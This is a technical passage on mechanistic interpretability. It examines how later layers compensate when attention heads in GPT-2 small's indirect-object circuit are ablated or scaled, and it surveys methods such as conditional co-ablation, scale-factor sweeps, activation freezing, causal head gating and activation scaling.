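Gong and colleagues measured compensation in this circuit in July 2026, using zero-ablation on 96 prompts for each of four random seeds. They removed the three main name movers together and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
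| 8 backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

Based on the direct contributions, the logit difference should have fallen by 2.52, but it fell by only 0.28. Later layers therefore offset about 89% of the expected drop.

The backup heads account for only about half of this. The other half comes from heads whose combined effect was against "Mary" before the ablation and in favor of it afterward. They include two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote, so part of the repair probably happened because these two heads stopped suppressing "Mary" when the name movers promoted it less.

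Removing the backup heads and the name movers together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding the effects of removing the 11 heads one at a time. About half of the original logit difference remained, so even this joint ablation doesn't remove everything that can produce the right name.

Either 2.52 or 0.28 could count as the name movers' importance. Someone who wants to delete the heads needs 0.28, because the smaller model will also benefit from the compensation, but explaining what produced "Mary" in the intact model requires a figure closer to 2.52. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, which only have to separate important heads from unimportant ones, as long as the repair is incomplete. On IOI, the repair is nearly complete and can easily cause a search to classify an important head as unimportant.

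### Finding backups by ablating twice

A perfect backup has no effect in the intact model, so ablating it alone can't reveal it. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. A main path has strength $q$ and a backup has activation $a$, and the support for the right answer is

$$q + (1-q)\,a.$$

In the intact model, $q = 1$, so changing $a$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero. The backup therefore looks the same as a head with no role. Once the main path is gone, $q = 0$ and the support depends entirely on $a$.

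In the same example, if $a = 1$, the support is 1 for every value of $q$, so soft ablation of the main path never changes the score. The researcher can detect the backup only by ablating it as well, which causes a loss of $1-q$. With the main path at half strength, this loss is half what it would be with the main path gone.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads $S$. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after ablating the heads in $M$. The score for head $u$ is

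$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

The score is the size of a head's effect without the main heads minus its size with them. A backup head scores high because its effect grows without them. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

The size $\mathcal{E}$ covers the whole vocabulary and doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the logit of token $i$ changes by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token probability $p_i$, then

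$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift shared by all the tokens, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The test used the three name movers as $S$ and measured how well the score ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. It used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

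| Score | Measured on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one head | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating one head | Model without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Difference between the two | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. The same gradient score reached an AUC of 0.938 when Gong and colleagues subtracted its value in the intact model from its value after the removal. Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included about six.

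### Controls for the backup search

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. On new prompts, removing these sets gave an average AUC of only about 0.40. Removing the circuit's induction heads, which cut the logit difference by 1.34, gave 0.36.

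All eight backup heads are in the last three layers, so a score that favored late heads could also do well. When the candidates came only from those layers, the AUC was still 0.909. The AUC was between 0.941 and 0.974 when the replacement values were zeros, means, random draws or noise.

The labels are a harder problem because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that responded, which is close to what the new score measures. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads, choosing those that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The new score's AUC for these five heads was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

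The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Over 12 tests covering four types of head, the score's average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.123. In eight other models, removing the main induction heads and ten heads chosen by the score always did more damage than removing the main induction heads and ten random heads. But in three of the eight, removing the next-strongest induction heads instead of the ten chosen by the score did even more damage.

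### Removing part of the name movers' output

Gong and colleagues also ran a soft ablation, multiplying the outputs of all three name movers by the same factor. The table adds three quantities calculated from their results. The expected loss is the removed fraction times the direct contribution of 2.519, and the share offset is the part of that loss that didn't appear in the logit difference.

| Removed | $s$ | Logit difference | Share of full loss | Expected loss | Share offset | Length of backup outputs, relative to intact |
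|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.583 | 0% | 0 | n/a | 1.000 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.502 | 36% | 0.63 | 87% | 1.038 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.441 | 63% | 1.26 | 89% | 1.077 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.398 | 82% | 1.89 | 90% | 1.114 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.357 | 100% | 2.52 | 91% | 1.150 |

Removing half of the head's output lowers the logit difference by 0.142, about 63% of the 0.226 drop from removing all of it. This percentage uses the sweep's own endpoints because the sweep ends at 2.357, rather than the 2.290 of the main test.

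Soft ablation therefore still triggers self-repair, though less of it. The backups' outputs grow by 7.7% at $s = 0.5$, compared with 15.0% at $s = 0$. But the expected loss also halves, and later layers offset nearly the same share of it. Even at $s = 0.75$, the observed loss is only about an eighth of the expected loss, compared with an eleventh at $s = 0$. Shrinking the heads less gives a slightly better but still very poor estimate of the name movers' direct contribution.

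Shrinking the head's output even less probably wouldn't help much to isolate its direct effect. The slope at full strength also includes the response of later layers, because the gradient passes through them. To measure the direct effect, the researcher has to stop those layers from responding.

The loss isn't proportional to the fraction removed. Removing the first quarter causes a loss of 0.081 and removing the last adds only 0.041, so multiplying the first loss by four would overestimate the full loss by 43%. The backups' outputs, by contrast, grow in nearly equal steps. The extra loss from ablating a backup also rises almost evenly, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them fully removed.

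The bend may therefore come from other components, such as the negative name movers or the normalization. It could also come from the backups themselves, since the length of an output is a crude measure of its effect. Their direct contribution tripled while their outputs became only 15% longer.

The even steps suggest that the backups respond gradually. If they had stayed at their resting level until the name movers fell below some threshold, the averages would have been flat and then jumped. However, averaging over many prompts could still hide abrupt changes at different factors on different prompts. The sweep also covers only three heads, always weakened together, on one task.

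### Reserve capacity or a constant opposition

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that an ablation activates a reserve. They argue that compensating components already respond to the main signal in the intact model, and that an ablation merely changes the size of that signal. As the corruption fraction $k$ moves a component toward its value on the partner prompt, a later component's contribution should follow a straight line:

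$$E(k) = \text{own} + \gamma\,(1-2k).$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component contributes more as the signal weakens.

In a test on 300 pairs of IOI sentences, two name movers were shifted toward the values they take when the names in the sentence are exchanged. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed a line with a clearly negative slope. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

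On this evidence, later layers compensate for weaker name movers mainly through reduced suppression, and the backup heads add much less. Gong and colleagues found a more even split, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because one inserted the opposite name and measured each head's total effect, while the other removed the output and measured direct contributions.

The gradual rise in Gong and colleagues' sweep fits Ahmad and colleagues' account, as does the fact that the backups already contributed 0.567 in the intact model, but neither result proves it. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at $k = 0.25$ and $k = 0.75$, which Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, though the researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might predict them equally well. Beyond $k = 1$, where the inserted signal is stronger than any the two sentences produce, most responses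 leveled off.

Both accounts imply that later layers compensate for soft ablation. If their response is linear in the scaling factor, even a slight reduction in the head's output causes some compensation.

### Freezing parts of the response

Researchers can locate the compensation by recording some later-layer activations in the intact model, then ablating the head while holding those activations at their recorded values. Comparing the result with an ordinary ablation, in which the activations are free to change, shows how much their changes affect the output. This method works for any scaling factor $s$.

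| Frozen at intact values | What can still respond | What the difference from ordinary ablation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization divisors | Heads and MLPs | Rescaling |
| Later attention patterns | Values, MLPs and normalization | Changes in where later heads attend |
| Outputs of chosen heads | All other components | Repair by those heads |
| All later outputs and divisors | Nothing | The whole indirect effect |

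Freezing the divisors in the normalization layers tests whether backups only appear to grow because normalization amplifies them. When Gong and colleagues froze every such divisor in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 81% of their growth, the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore made the backups harder to detect and did not create them.

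Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization during ablations, or at least avoiding zero-ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked on a true-or-false task. But they swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They advise keeping the control for rescaling with any method that removes an output, which includes soft ablation.

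Freezing the later attention patterns, or frozen-pattern ablation, prevents later heads from attending to different words. If $A_{ij}$ and $v_j$ are a later head's attention weights and values in the intact model, and $A'_{ij}$ and $v'_j$ are those after the ablation, the change in its weighted sum is

$$\sum_j A'_{ij}v'_j - \sum_j A_{ij}v_j = \sum_j (A'_{ij}-A_{ij})\,v'_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v'_j-v_j).$$

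Freezing the attention patterns of later heads removes compensation that comes from changes in where they attend, such as a backup head attending more to "Mary". Compensation remains when a backup head attends to the same words but copies altered content from them.

For the name movers, the first term should account for most of the response. If the researcher weakens them only at the final "to", the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same, because those positions can't receive information from "to". In later heads, only the query, key and value at "to" can change. Unless a backup head attends strongly to "to", it can respond only by changing how much it attends to the earlier words.

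The weights are consistent with this. Ahmad and colleagues compared the directions the two name movers write to with the directions the ten later heads read from. Heads whose queries were better aligned with the name movers' output responded more strongly (rank correlation 0.82), while alignment with keys or values didn't predict the response. With only ten heads, this result is suggestive. An ablation with frozen attention patterns would test it directly, although the MLPs and the normalization could still compensate.

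Freezing heads at their intact outputs during an ablation measures how much their response contributes. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups this way, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When the backups were free to respond, their direct contribution grew by 1.11, so other components apparently made up for about half of the frozen response.

A large loss from freezing heads doesn't show that they are backups, though. Freezing the eight heads with the highest intact gradient scores, none of them a known backup, produced a loss of 1.36, more than twice the loss from freezing the known backups. Freezing any head whose output changes helpfully after the ablation will produce a loss, even if the head normally suppresses the right name and has merely stopped doing so.

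## Experiments that vary the scale factor

A sweep repeats the same soft ablation at several values of $s$ and plots the score against $s$. The curve can distinguish heads that get the same score at one value of $s$. The table gives made-up results for five heads in a model whose logit difference is 4 with every head intact.

| Curve | $s=1$ | $0.75$ | $0.5$ | $0.25$ | $0$ | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
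| Proportional | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | The score follows the size of the head's output |
| Early-saturating | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Later layers need the head near full strength |
| Threshold | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 | A weak signal is enough |
| Flat | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | The head has no net effect on this score |
| Reversing | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | A weakened output misleads later layers |

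A test at $s=0$ alone would assign equal importance to the first three heads and none to the other two, while a test at $s=0.5$ alone couldn't distinguish the proportional head from the reversing one.

### What the shapes suggest

A proportional curve can also come from averaging. If each prompt's answer flips at its own value of $s$, and those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average accuracy falls in a straight line even though each answer changes abruptly. Plotting a few prompts separately would show the jumps.

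A curve that saturates early may also mean that compensation limits further loss after the first reduction. The curve from Gong and colleagues' IOI sweep bends this way, though less sharply than the one in the table.

The choice of score can produce a threshold curve. Suppose the logit difference is $5s-1$, so it falls evenly from 4 to −1 as $s$ goes from 1 to 0. Accuracy on that prompt stays perfect until $s$ reaches 0.2 and then drops to zero, even though the logit difference falls steadily throughout.

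The three units in the earlier example, which respond to a head output of 4 but not to 3 or 5, give a reversing curve. If the head normally outputs 5, the units are inactive at $s=1$, most active at $s=0.8$, and inactive again from $s=0.6$ down to zero. A researcher who tested only $s=0.5$ and $s=0$ would miss any damage they do.

### One factor, different doses

A sweep uses the same $s$ for every input, but the same $s$ can weaken the signal on one input and exaggerate it on another. Ahmad and colleagues provide a way to measure this. They take a single activation and a pair of prompts with opposite answers. If the activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

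$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is 1 at the prompt's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. Substituting $v=s\,a$ gives the dose under soft ablation:

$$\lambda = s+(1-s)\,\frac{2m}{\Delta}.$$

In the earlier example of an output that is 5 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest, the doses are:

| $s$ | Dose where the output was 5 | Dose where the output was 3 | Average |
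|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

The average dose equals $s$, because the partner prompt has the opposite $\Delta$ and the second term cancels. If later layers responded linearly at every dose, the average effect would be proportional to $1-s$. But halving the output already pushes both doses outside the range from −1 to 1, where the activation's natural values lie.

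Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were nearly linear only within the natural range. They tested 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons, in four language models on a true-or-false task. For 68 of the directions, the response had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the response range. Responses leveled off beyond a dose of −1, so a response curve could bend simply because the sweep left the natural range.

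Total ablations have the same problem. Zero-ablation gives a dose of $2m/\Delta$, which is large for pairs whose activations barely differ. Mean-ablation is close to neutral on average, but not for every individual pair.

### Halving heads and removing them

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* compared scaling with removal on heads that influence how often chat models comply with harmful requests. Multiplying the outputs of selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.0 changed compliance only weakly and inconsistently, even for heads ranked as important in an ablation test. Adding a bias to their attention scores also had weak, inconsistent effects. Removing the top-ranked heads reduced compliance much more and left behavior on ordinary requests close to normal.

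The paper concludes that partial scaling is a poor approximation to removal. If the effect were proportional to the change in scale factor, halving the heads' output would have half the effect of removing it, and scaling by 1.5 would have an effect equal in size and opposite in direction to scaling by 0.5. The weak effect at 0.5 and the larger one at 0 suggest a threshold between those two factors.

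That interpretation is plausible but rests on few settings. Only one of the three factors weakens the heads, and no factor between 0 and 0.5 was tested, so it is unclear where in that range the change occurs. The outcome is also a yes-or-no judgment of each response, so halving the heads' output could weaken the model's tendency to comply without changing many judgments.

The selection of heads also favors removal over halving. The researchers screened heads by simple statistics, such as how much the size of a head's output changed, and then kept those with the largest effects when removed. Testing on new prompts guards against heads that did well by chance, but it doesn't correct this bias. Heads chosen for their response to halving might have shown a smaller gap between the two interventions.

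### A flat curve and its margin of error

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, ran a finer sweep on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The model turns noise into an image over many steps, using a transformer that processes text and image tokens together. They weakened attention sinks rather than whole heads. Attention sinks are tokens that receive an outsized share of attention.

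They intervened in two places. In the attention scores, they added $\log\eta$ to the sink's score before the softmax, with $\eta$ set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.01 or 0. If the sink originally received a share $a$ of the attention, it then receives

$$a'=\frac{\eta\,a}{1-(1-\eta)\,a},$$

and the other tokens take up the difference. A sink with a 9.5% share keeps 5.0% at $\eta=0.5$, while every other share grows by 5%. In the values, they moved the sink's vector halfway to the mean over tokens, replaced it with that mean, or set it to zero.

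Both sweeps gave flat curves. The table shows the results for the attention scores from 32 prompts. CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its text, and ImageReward predicts human preferences. Each column gives the average change with its 95% confidence interval.

| $\eta$ | CLIP-T | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0017) | −0.002 (−0.032 to 0.027) |
| 0.25 | −0.0004 (−0.0031 to 0.0017) | −0.014 (−0.075 to 0.030) |
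| 0.1 | 0.0009 (−0.0022 to 0.0041) | −0.039 (−0.135 to 0.023) |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 (−0.0023 to 0.0028) | −0.028 (−0.126 to 0.029) |
| 0 | −0.0001 (−0.0034 to 0.0025) | −0.030 (−0.120 to 0.029) |

Every interval includes zero, so the sweep found no reliable effect, but this does not show that there is none. Wu and Summa treat CLIP-T changes smaller than 0.002 as negligible, and call a curve practically flat if every interval includes zero and every average change is below that limit. All five CLIP-T intervals extend past −0.002, so a loss that Wu and Summa would count as meaningful remains possible at each setting. To rule out a meaningful change, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.002 and 0.002.

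The width of the intervals is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so about 70 prompts would narrow the interval at $\eta=0$ to ±0.002. That would keep it within the limit only if the average were exactly zero. For ImageReward, four of the five intervals extend past the limit of 0.05, and the averages tend to fall as suppression increases. But the five settings share prompts and random seeds, so their agreement in direction is weak evidence of a decline.

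The evidence for complete suppression is stronger. In a separate test on 553 prompts, removing the strongest sink for each head in one layer changed CLIP-T by −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007, which lies entirely within the limits.

The sweep may not have weakened the strongest sinks at all. Wu and Summa report that full suppression cut the sink's attention 44,000-fold, but they measured this at the first token position, which was the strongest sink less than 0.2% of the time. If the sweep also acted at the first position, its flat curves are weak evidence about the strongest sinks.

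A flat curve also shows only that the plotted score stayed the same. On 64 prompts, masking the top sink for all heads in a layer changed the images' appearance about six times as much as masking a random token (perceptual distances of 0.347 and 0.053), though the images still matched their text. When Wu and Summa masked 10 or 50 tokens instead of one, a second model of human preferences rated the results lower than after random masking, an effect that the sweep over strength had not shown.

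### Strengthening heads against a false statement

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, increased the factor instead of reducing it. They gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by repeating "Google" or by recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small preferred the factually correct answer on only 4% of 10,000 prompts.

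Two of its heads, which act as negative name movers on the IOI task, lower the score of the repeated false answer. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last token to that answer by $\alpha$ in both heads. They did this after the softmax and left the other weights alone, so each head's output becomes

$$h_i' = h_i+(\alpha-1)\,A_{ij}\,W_O v_j.$$

This scales one token's contribution and not the whole head. At $\alpha=0$ the head would still write what it takes from the other tokens.

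The experiments used a scale factor of 5, which gave the most factual answers of the four values tested (2, 5, 10 and 100). With this factor, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B each gave the factual answer on 50% of prompts, up from 30% in Pythia-6.9B. Removing the two GPT-2 heads instead reduced factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Factors of 10 and 100 did no better than 5, so the curve must level off or reverse somewhere above 5. Very large factors probably disrupt the model in other ways. If the original weight is 0.5, the head's weights sum to 3 at $\alpha=5$ and to 50.5 at $\alpha=100$, while later layers normally receive output from weights that sum to 1.

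The rise of 46 points isn't directly comparable to the fall of about 3.5. A share that starts at 4% can't fall by more than 4 points, so a sweep from 1 to 0 would look almost flat however much the heads mattered. The logit difference between the two answers has no such floor. Also, choosing the factor that maximizes the effect measures how far these heads can push the model, not how much they contribute at their usual strength.

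In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and described the choice of heads, the number of heads and the scale factor as "somewhat arbitrarily decided". They kept $\alpha=5$ to allow comparison with the original. They call the procedure ablation, although it strengthens the heads' response to the false answer. On a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, the procedure raised GPT-2 small's share of factual answers from 5.0% to 46.2%, close to the original result.

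The effect depended heavily on the prompts. With the same heads and factor, the share of factual answers was 50.2% when the prompt began with "Validate" and 30.8% when it began with "Review". The model gave the factual answer most often on topics such as cars and computers, where product names often include the company that makes them. A factor that works best on one set of prompts may therefore be a poor choice for another.

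In Llama-3.1-8B, Dotsinski and colleagues used a factor of 0 on one head that favored the false answer, and factors of 5 and 50 on two heads that favored the fact. They describe the factors of 0 and 5 as only mildly effective, raising factual answers from 15% to 22%. Because the factors were applied to different heads, these results can't show whether a factor between them would have worked better.

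### Fixed factors and factors set by their effect

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* defines a suppression strength $\beta$ and multiplies each head's output by $1-\beta$. This definition would allow a full sweep, but all the reported ablations use $\beta=1$, or $s=0$. The paper cites head-pruning studies as precedent for the procedure but doesn't explain why it omits partial strengths. Full removal is reasonable for screening more than a thousand heads for large effects, but it doesn't show how much of each head's output the model needs.

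In a related test from the same study, the researchers replaced the selected heads' outputs with those from a different question, and the log-probability of the right answer hardly changed in several models. In two of them it started at about −0.0001, a probability of 99.99%. If we treat all the wrong answers as a single alternative, the logit difference is then about 9.2. Halving it to 4.6 would lower the log-probability by only 0.01 nats, so a sweep scored by log-probability could look flat even if the logit difference fell by half.

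*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates heads in ranked order and, where necessary, scales down the last one, choosing the factor that brings the intervention's effect to a set target. This allows a comparison of models at equal damage, which using the same $s$ in each model would not guarantee. The approach works best when damage grows steadily as $s$ falls. If damage instead reverses direction along the way, two factors can do the same damage for different reasons.

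*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses eight scale factors to check whether the effect of a set of heads grows steadily: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. At 0, each head has the output it produces after the researchers block selected attention links, and at 1 it has its normal output. The output at 0 comes from the same prompt, so even this setting is a partial ablation. The experiment also includes neutral questions, whose answers should stay stable, to help separate a specific effect from general damage.

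### Zero and the mean in one sweep

No published sweep seems to shrink the same heads both toward zero and toward their mean. Wu and Summa come close by changing value vectors to their mean, a point halfway to it, or zero. But they change only one token's values, average over tokens instead of inputs, and test no point partway to zero. Ahmad and colleagues put zero- and mean-ablation on the same dose scale, but mostly for neurons.

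Such a sweep would take little compute and would separate two causes of damage. The curves for shrinking toward zero and toward the mean both start from the intact model, and at any lower $s$ the head's output differs between them only by the constant $(1-s)\mu$. If the score falls when the output shrinks toward zero but not toward the mean, the model was relying on the constant part. If both curves fall together, the loss of the input-dependent part is the more likely cause.

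### Choosing factors and controls

These results justify reporting several factors, including zero. Testing only a factor of 0.5 in the consistency-training study would have made the heads look unimportant, while testing only removal would have missed the weak response to halving their outputs. Factors of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 take four runs per head, or 576 runs for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. If the curve is still flat at 0.25, an extra run at 0.1 can help locate a threshold below 0.25. Fixing the factors in advance prevents a researcher from reporting only the one with the most striking result.

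The curve should also include a run at $s=1$ with the ablation code active. Wu and Summa installed their code with the intervention switched off and got images that matched the originals pixel for pixel. This rules out side effects of the code, but the code could still be intervening on the wrong component.

Each scale factor also needs a control with random heads, ideally matched by layer. In Gong and colleagues' IOI sweep, the outputs of random heads grew by at most 0.6%, far less than the outputs of the backup heads.

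The number of random orderings limits what the comparison can show. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads cumulatively and compares each ranking with five random orderings. Even if a ranking does more damage than all five, another random ordering would have a one in six chance of doing the same. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 20 random orderings. The points along each random curve also aren't independent, because if an ordering removes an essential head early, the damage persists at every later point.

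## Experiments that learn the scale factor

A sweep gives all the chosen heads the same factor. Trying every combination of just five values for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take $5^{144}$ runs, so researchers who want a separate factor for each head fit the factors by gradient descent. They freeze the model's weights and adjust all the factors together to improve a score. If every factor starts at 1, the first step uses the gradients from which Michel and colleagues compute their importance score. Later steps recompute the gradients with the heads already rescaled.

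### The objective and its penalty

For factors $s_1,\dots,s_n$ between 0 and 1, often called gates, a typical objective is

$$\min_{s}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\,s)\big] \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

The first term is the loss on the right answer $y$. The second is a penalty that adds $\lambda$ for every fully open gate. The penalty drives a gate to zero if its head has no effect on the task. Without the penalty, that gate would stay wherever it started, because changing it would not affect the first term.

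A gate settles between 0 and 1 only where opening it slightly further would lower the loss by exactly as much as it would raise the penalty. Suppose scaling one head by $s$ adds $2(1-s)^2$ nats to the loss, so removing the head adds 2 nats. The gate then settles at $s = 1-\lambda/4$, which is 0.9 for $\lambda = 0.4$ and 0.5 for $\lambda = 2$, although the head is equally important in both cases. A fitted gate of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model needs half of the head's output, or that the head matters half as much as one with a gate of 1.

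### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit the gates under opposite penalties and compare the results. Each gate $G_i$ multiplies one head's output just before the output projection, and the objective is

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p(y\mid x;\,G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_i \sigma^{-1}(G_i).$$

The function $\sigma^{-1}$ maps a gate $G_i$ to $\log\frac{G_i}{1-G_i}$, which is unbounded, so the value is clipped to keep the penalty from overwhelming the loss. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them shut.

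The first fit uses $\lambda = 0$. Two more fits start from its result, one with a positive $\lambda$, giving the gates $G^+$, and one with a negative $\lambda$, giving $G^-$. Because these two fits share a starting point, differences between them should come from the penalty rather than from separate training paths.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
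| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A facilitating head's gate stays open even when the penalty favors closing it, an interfering head's gate stays closed even when the penalty favors opening it, and an irrelevant head's gate moves in whichever direction the penalty favors. The running text of *Causal Head Gating* gives a different formula for irrelevance, $G^-(1-G^+)$, but the one in the table fits the definition. The scheme works best when gates end near 0 or 1. A head with both gates at 0.5 scores 0.5 for facilitating, 0.5 for interfering and 0.25 for irrelevant, so a cutoff of 0.5 would label it both facilitating and interfering.

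Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax questions, commonsense questions and worked solutions to mathematics problems, with ten random seeds for each combination. Fitting takes minutes. The method needs only ordinary text to predict, so it also works on long solutions that have no matched altered prompt. The table shows the percentage of heads with a score of at least 0.5. The last two columns give the range across the four models.

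| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0 | 25.6 | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 |
| Commonsense | 64.6 | 27.4 | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 52.6 | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 |

On syntax, about a quarter of the heads are facilitating in a typical run, but almost none are facilitating in every run. Redundancy between heads could cause this. If two heads do the same job and the loss depends only on $s_A + s_B$, then $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all give the same loss and the same penalty on the sum of the gates. Each run can end with a different split, so neither head's gate means much without the other's.

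Redundancy less naturally explains why some heads switch between helping and harming. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were labeled facilitating for syntax in at least one run and 59.2% were labeled interfering in at least one, so at least 27.7% received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or harm depending on which other heads are active. Some of the switching may also be noise in the fitting. Either way, a label from a single run is poor evidence of what a head does.

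The researchers checked the labels by ablation. Starting from the $G^+$ gates, they ranked the heads by each score and went down the ranking, setting gates to 0 (off) or 1 (on). At each step they compared the log-probability of the target text with those heads off and on. Turning off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, turning off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and turning off interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left.

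The fitted gates therefore predict the direction of the effect of fully removing a head, which a soft factor doesn't guarantee. But the test kept all the other gates at their fitted values. In the intact model, the interfering heads are still on, so removing the same head could have a different effect. Han et al. (2025) found in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that suppressing heads outside a task's main group can improve performance, which is some separate evidence for interfering heads.

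A second check used causal mediation, which copies a head's output from one prompt into a matched prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the heads identified by causal mediation had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest, on six tasks with words, such as antonyms, and on tasks about abstract patterns. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, since a head may be needed in only some solutions.

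The same gates can separate two ways of posing a task. Nam and colleagues fitted them on five word tasks, minimizing the loss on prompts to retain minus the loss on prompts to forget, and tested them on a sixth task, forming plurals. Gates fitted to retain prompts with worked examples and forget prompts with instructions reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The reverse fit worked less well, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples, as intended, but also to 21% with instructions, which it was supposed to retain.

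### Activation scaling

An earlier method allows factors above 1 and below 0. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, replace an activation $h$ with

$$h' = (1+\beta\alpha)\,h,$$

so the scale factor is $s = 1+\beta\alpha$. The number $\alpha$ is learned, and $\beta$ sets the strength and direction of the whole intervention. With $\alpha = -0.3$, the factor is 0.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.3 at $\beta = -1$. Most of the experiments scale the outputs of whole attention layers and MLPs, with a separate $\alpha$ for each layer and token position.

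The factors should make the model prefer the right answer at $\beta = 1$ and the wrong one at $\beta = -1$. Let $d_+$ and $d_-$ be the logit differences at these two settings. Written as a cost to minimize, the objective is

$$\underbrace{\max(0,\,m-d_+)+\max(0,\,m+d_-)}_{\text{effectiveness}}\;+\;\lambda_F\underbrace{\big(D_+ + D_-\big)}_{\text{faithfulness}}\;+\;\lambda_M\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i|\alpha_i|}_{\text{minimality}},$$

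with the first two terms averaged over prompts. The margin $m$ is how far ahead the preferred answer has to be. $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the KL divergences between the model's predictions with and without the intervention, and they discourage changes to unrelated tokens. They also cover the two answers themselves, so faithfulness works partly against effectiveness.

The minimality term pulls each $\alpha$ toward 0, and so each factor toward 1. This leaves an unneeded component at full strength, whereas a penalty on open gates would remove it. The factor alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a component matters.

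Stoehr and colleagues compared these factors with steering vectors, which add a learned vector to each activation instead of rescaling it. For a 19-token prompt and one location in each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, scaling needs 912 learned numbers and steering needs 1,459,200. They tested both methods on a version of IOI and on questions about capital cities that followed a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris".

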